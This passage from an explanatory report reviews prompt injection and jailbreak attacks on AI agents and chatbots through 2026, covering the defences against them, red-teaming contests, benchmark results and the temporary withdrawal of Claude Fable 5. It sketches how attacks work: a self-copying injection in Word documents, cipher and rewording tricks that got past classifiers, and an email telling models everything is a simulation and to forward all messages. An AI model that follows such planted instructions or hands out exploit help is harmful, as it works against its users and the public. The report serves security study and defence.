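This is a striking result, but 720 failed attempts can't establish that the true success rate is zero. A rate of about 0.4% could have produced the same result even if every attempt had been independent. The attempts weren't independent, because they covered only 72 scenarios. Even a rate that low would matter for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day, since an attacker would get many tries. Willison said he would love to believe the problem was solved, but wanted more independent confirmation.

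Less than three weeks later, he reported that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack on Claude Code in auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. In a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the hostile program, but auto mode blocked it from doing so. Willison later agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the attacker's website. The attack exploited the agent's working environment. It therefore doesn't contradict the score of 0 out of 720, although it could still let an attacker take over a user's computer.

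Other products did worse. In July 2026 Willison described a prompt injection against Microsoft's Copilot for Word that could spread by itself, because Copilot would copy the hidden instructions from one document into the next. After 144 days to respond, Microsoft still had no fix for the whole class of attack.

Kolter argued in the 2026 interview that simply making a model bigger doesn't make it more resistant to attacks. He said models had improved because developers trained them specifically to resist attacks. Fredrikson pointed to a chart from the team's own benchmark that showed almost no relation between models' scores on a test of difficult science questions and how often injections succeeded against them.

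Gray Swan also compared agents with people in a contest where attackers could either send a deceptive message to a person doing tasks on the web or plant an injection for an agent doing the same tasks. Skilled attackers fooled the people 60% to 70% of the time, Fredrikson said, while a couple of the models were fooled only a handful of times. People came fourth in the ranking. He did not conclude that agents were now safer than people, because the two fail in different ways. Some of the best models would still be fooled by an email saying that everything was a simulation and telling them to forward all future messages to a stranger.

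### Fixing the model or limiting what it can do

Kolter doubts that anyone will soon rule out prompt injection completely. He compared that goal to bug-free software, which is worth aiming for, but "we're probably not going to get there, at least not that soon". People still use imperfect software productively, and he expects them to do the same with agents. Fredrikson thought the comparison held only partly, because programmers know how to fix common kinds of memory errors in ordinary code, but nobody has an equally clear fix for a model that has followed the wrong instruction.

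If the model can't be made fully trustworthy, its owner can still limit the damage. Willison coined the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that together make an injection dangerous, which are that the agent reads material from strangers, has access to private information, and can send information out. An agent that reads hostile email but can't transmit anything may write a bad summary, but it can't leak the user's files. Restricting the agent in this way has a great advantage over training because it doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack.

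In practice, this means running the agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of a computer, with restricted access to the network and no passwords within reach. Rehberger recommended these measures after his attack on Claude Code, and Willison agreed that a sandbox was the only safe way to run an agent that might attract an attacker. Kolter had also argued in 2025 for limits on the actions that agents may take. Gray Swan's filter applies the idea at a finer grain, by checking each action against the customer's own rules. Fredrikson said that it makes little sense to halt an agent after three hours of work merely because it has read an injection, and that the filter should step in if the agent is about to break a rule. (He and Kolter have a product to sell here, although Willison, who doesn't sell it, reaches much the same view about permissions.)

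Anthropic had restricted which web addresses its Claude chatbot could open, so that a hostile page could not make it send private data to an address the attacker chose. Willison reported in July 2026 that Ayush Paul had found a gap in the rule and used it to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by stopping the tool from following links inside pages it had fetched. Changing a faulty rule in this way is the ordinary kind of repair that Fredrikson said models lack.

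The same month, Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The flaw let other browser extensions trigger the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's email and calendar. It was a conventional software flaw that did not involve prompt injection, but its severity still depended on permissions. Manifold Security, which found it, rated it high by default and critical for users who had let the assistant act without asking.

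Many users will want to do that. In the 2025 discussion with Kolter, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described building an agent that asked him to press a key before it ran any command on his computer. He said the obvious next step was to make it more autonomous, because it is tiresome to check everything or to work with an assistant that has no more access than an untrusted contractor. Kolter replied that removing the key press doesn't require removing every other limit.

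The key press may not have given users much protection. In a 2026 Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Auto mode would have blocked 89% of those commands, but Willison noted that it would still have let 11% through.

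## What defences and tests since 2023 show

When Fredrikson said in 2023 that nobody had a convincing way to stop the suffix attack, a chatbot's main protection was its own safety training. Since then, the strongest defences have added a safeguard classifier, a separate model that screens the user's messages or the chatbot's answers and blocks the harmful ones. It can stop a jailbreak that has already got past the chatbot's safety training.

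### A filter outside the chatbot

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Anthropic built. It starts from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow. The company's own summary, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes many questions and answers, some that the rules allow and some that they forbid. Software then translates and rewords them, or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and the researchers train the classifiers on the results.

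One classifier checks the user's message. The other checks the chatbot's answer after each token and estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A suffix of the 2023 kind makes the chatbot more likely to comply, but the output classifier receives only the harmful answer, without the suffix. An attacker might ask for an encoded answer, so the researchers trained the input classifier to block such requests.

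In 2023, Kolter suspected that OpenAI had tried a check on ChatGPT's answers and dropped it because it annoyed ordinary users. Any such filter therefore has to stop attackers without annoying everyone else.

For the first, Anthropic paid people to attack a prototype guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a practice known as red-teaming. It gave them ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to all ten, each with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because someone without expertise would need many correct answers in a row to make a weapon, and couldn't tell which ones were wrong.

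Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task, and none of their 113 reports answered all ten questions. When the researchers required full detail, no report answered more than five. The better reports often succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by defeating the classifiers. Participants reworded questions until they sounded harmless, or drew out very long answers that scored points for their length.

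The prototype failed the second test because it refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic. Sharma and colleagues then built a cheaper version that screened only for chemical weapons, and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals of ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000, and the cost of running the model rose by 23.7%. When the improved method covered the prototype's wider range of subjects, it wrongly refused about 1.7% of traffic. These results are good, but participants in the bounty programme never attacked the improved version.

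The researchers also reran a sample of the participants' prompts with different layers of defence switched on. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no safety training, a low starting rate because many of them had watered down the question. Safety training alone made little difference, lowering the rate to 14%. Adding an input classifier cut it to 2%, and using both classifiers cut it to 0.5%.

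In February 2025 Anthropic let the public try to break its classifiers. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons, and 339 people spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Nobody answered all eight in the first five days, but then four entrants did, and one of them, a team of two, used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic pointed out that entrants had advantages a criminal wouldn't, because an automatic grader told them when an answer was detailed enough and the company left its classifiers unchanged all week. Even so, it took hundreds of people most of a week to produce one universal jailbreak, whereas in 2023 a program could generate new ones on demand.

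The output classifier read answers without the questions that prompted them, and codes and ciphers were among the tricks that got past it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) introduced a classifier that reads questions and answers together, along with probes that check the chatbot's internal activity for signs of harm. In more than 1,700 further hours of red-teaming, no attack got fully detailed answers to all eight questions.

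### Attackers who adapt

A defence can look strong because nobody has designed an attack for it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks to each one, with success rates above 90% for most. The 12 did not include Anthropic's classifiers, but they did include Circuit Breakers, a training method that Zou, the lead author of the 2023 attack, published with colleagues in 2024.

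### How the leading models compared in July 2026

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, tested four companies' flagship models against the same attacks. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and forums, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer assembled the other 500. The requests covered five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. If an attack did well on small samples, the researchers tried it on a full set of 72 requests in that field. They called it a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of them.

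| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |

These costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. The cost of breaking Grok was lower, at $24, for cyberattacks alone, according to the group's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The automatic judge missed about 24% of the real jailbreaks in a sample that people had checked, so the counts for Grok and Gemini may be too low.

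None of the 1,500 attacks was universal in any field against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though either model could still have answered some of the harmful requests. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound on the cost of finding a universal jailbreak by random search, if one exists. FAR.AI itself called the result "not a certificate of safety".

A larger limitation is that all the attacks were fixed in advance. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live model and adjust to its responses, because running one for so many requests would have cost too much. That excludes the 2023 suffix search, which they name, and the kind of attack that Nasr and colleagues consider the only convincing test. The comparison is therefore much better evidence that Grok and Gemini were weak than that Claude and GPT were strong.

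Investigators for the US Government Accountability Office had more success that autumn. They got past the safeguards on four major AI platforms and obtained plans for attacking an electrical grid and building an explosive, Gliha and Freeman (2026) reported in November in *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. This is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because succeeding on a few requests is much easier than succeeding on three quarters of 72.

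Some developers don't block everything that others do. US and UK government testers found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, allowed it to help develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. NIST, the US standards agency, published the finding. Kimi was also worse at hacking than the most capable US models, completing an average of 17 of 32 steps on a simulated company network, compared with their 28.5.

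Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without an outside filter, and the developer can't patch the downloaded copies. FAR.AI made this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro in *Security Stress Test*, adding that once someone shares a fixed attack that works, others can keep using it indefinitely.

### What 1.4% per attempt means

Kolter and Fredrikson's company, Gray Swan, publishes a different measure. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, current to December 2026, gives the chance that a single jailbreak attempt will succeed. For attempts to get help with chemical weapons, the figure is 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon.

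An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

At 1.4%, 50 attempts give a chance of about 51%. At 5.7%, an attacker reaches nearly the same chance after 12.

Real attempts aren't independent, so a calculation that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The 1.4% is an average over many attacks. If 1.4% of them always worked and the rest never did, someone who sent one attack 50 times would still have only a 1.4% chance of success. But a skilled attacker learns from each refusal, so the fiftieth attempt may be much better than the first. Once an attack has worked, it will probably work again.

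In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 entrants sent 5.7 million messages, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. If all attempts were equally likely to succeed, anyone who sent the average of more than 1,200 messages would be practically certain to succeed at least once, yet only 1,179 people did. Some of the rest probably gave up early, since about three quarters of people who stopped after ten tries would fail by chance alone. A small group of persistent or talented people accounts for most of the danger.

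Account bans matter because they limit how many times an attacker can try. If a company closes an account after five failed attempts, each with a 1.4% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance in the simple calculation falls from 51% to about 7%. The attacker can open another account, but that takes time and may leave a trail. In its 2025 summary, Anthropic proposed watching for users who repeatedly set off the classifiers, which it had not done during the public challenge. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, also treats monitoring and access control as defences in their own right.

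### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with classifiers to block the model's more dangerous hacking abilities. It also relied on monitoring, and kept customers' data for 30 days to help it investigate jailbreaks. Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work.

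On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. The order covered foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The order followed a report from researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

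Anthropic complied but objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company described the jailbreak as narrow and said that no tester had found a universal one. It suspected that no developer could yet make a model completely resistant. It argued that new releases would stop across the industry if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

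The government's reasons are harder to establish. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government did not initially publish the order, and called its breadth unprecedented. The law firm Mayer Brown later described the security case, based on press reports. A US company had reportedly warned senior officials that the bypass gave access to the model's unrestricted abilities, including finding unknown vulnerabilities and writing working exploits. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) questioned the legal basis for controlling access to a model in this way. But the firm thought the fear of foreign military intelligence using these models had some factual basis, given what they could reportedly do.

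Outside commentators also disagreed about the order. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quoted Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, who called it "simply cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising its product as a kind of weapon.

There is a reasonable case for withdrawing a model over one jailbreak if the jailbreak gives attackers something they couldn't get elsewhere. Fable had been out for three days, nobody could be sure that the gap Amazon had found was the only one, and a government can reverse a withdrawal but not a cyberattack. However, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, spotted the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest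 in that result, but if it is correct, withdrawing Fable kept nothing from attackers while taking a useful tool away from everyone else.

The two sides settled the matter with another classifier, trained by Anthropic, that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that officials had also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

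Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Such a scale would have given both sides in June something more specific to argue about than whether a jailbreak existed.

### Where the improvement came from

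The evidence on jailbreaks supports Kolter's view that models resist attacks better because their developers have deliberately worked on it, not because the models are bigger. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk for FAR.AI, the researcher Xander Davies credited the improvement to "effort and investment, not model capability". He said that all the safeguards were still vulnerable, and that getting past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests took about five hours.

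Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with the older Grok 4.3. The biological jailbreaks their expert had found in Grok 4.3 no longer worked universally in Grok 4.5, but in the other four fields the newer model had about as many universal jailbreaks, or more. The researchers attributed the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI.
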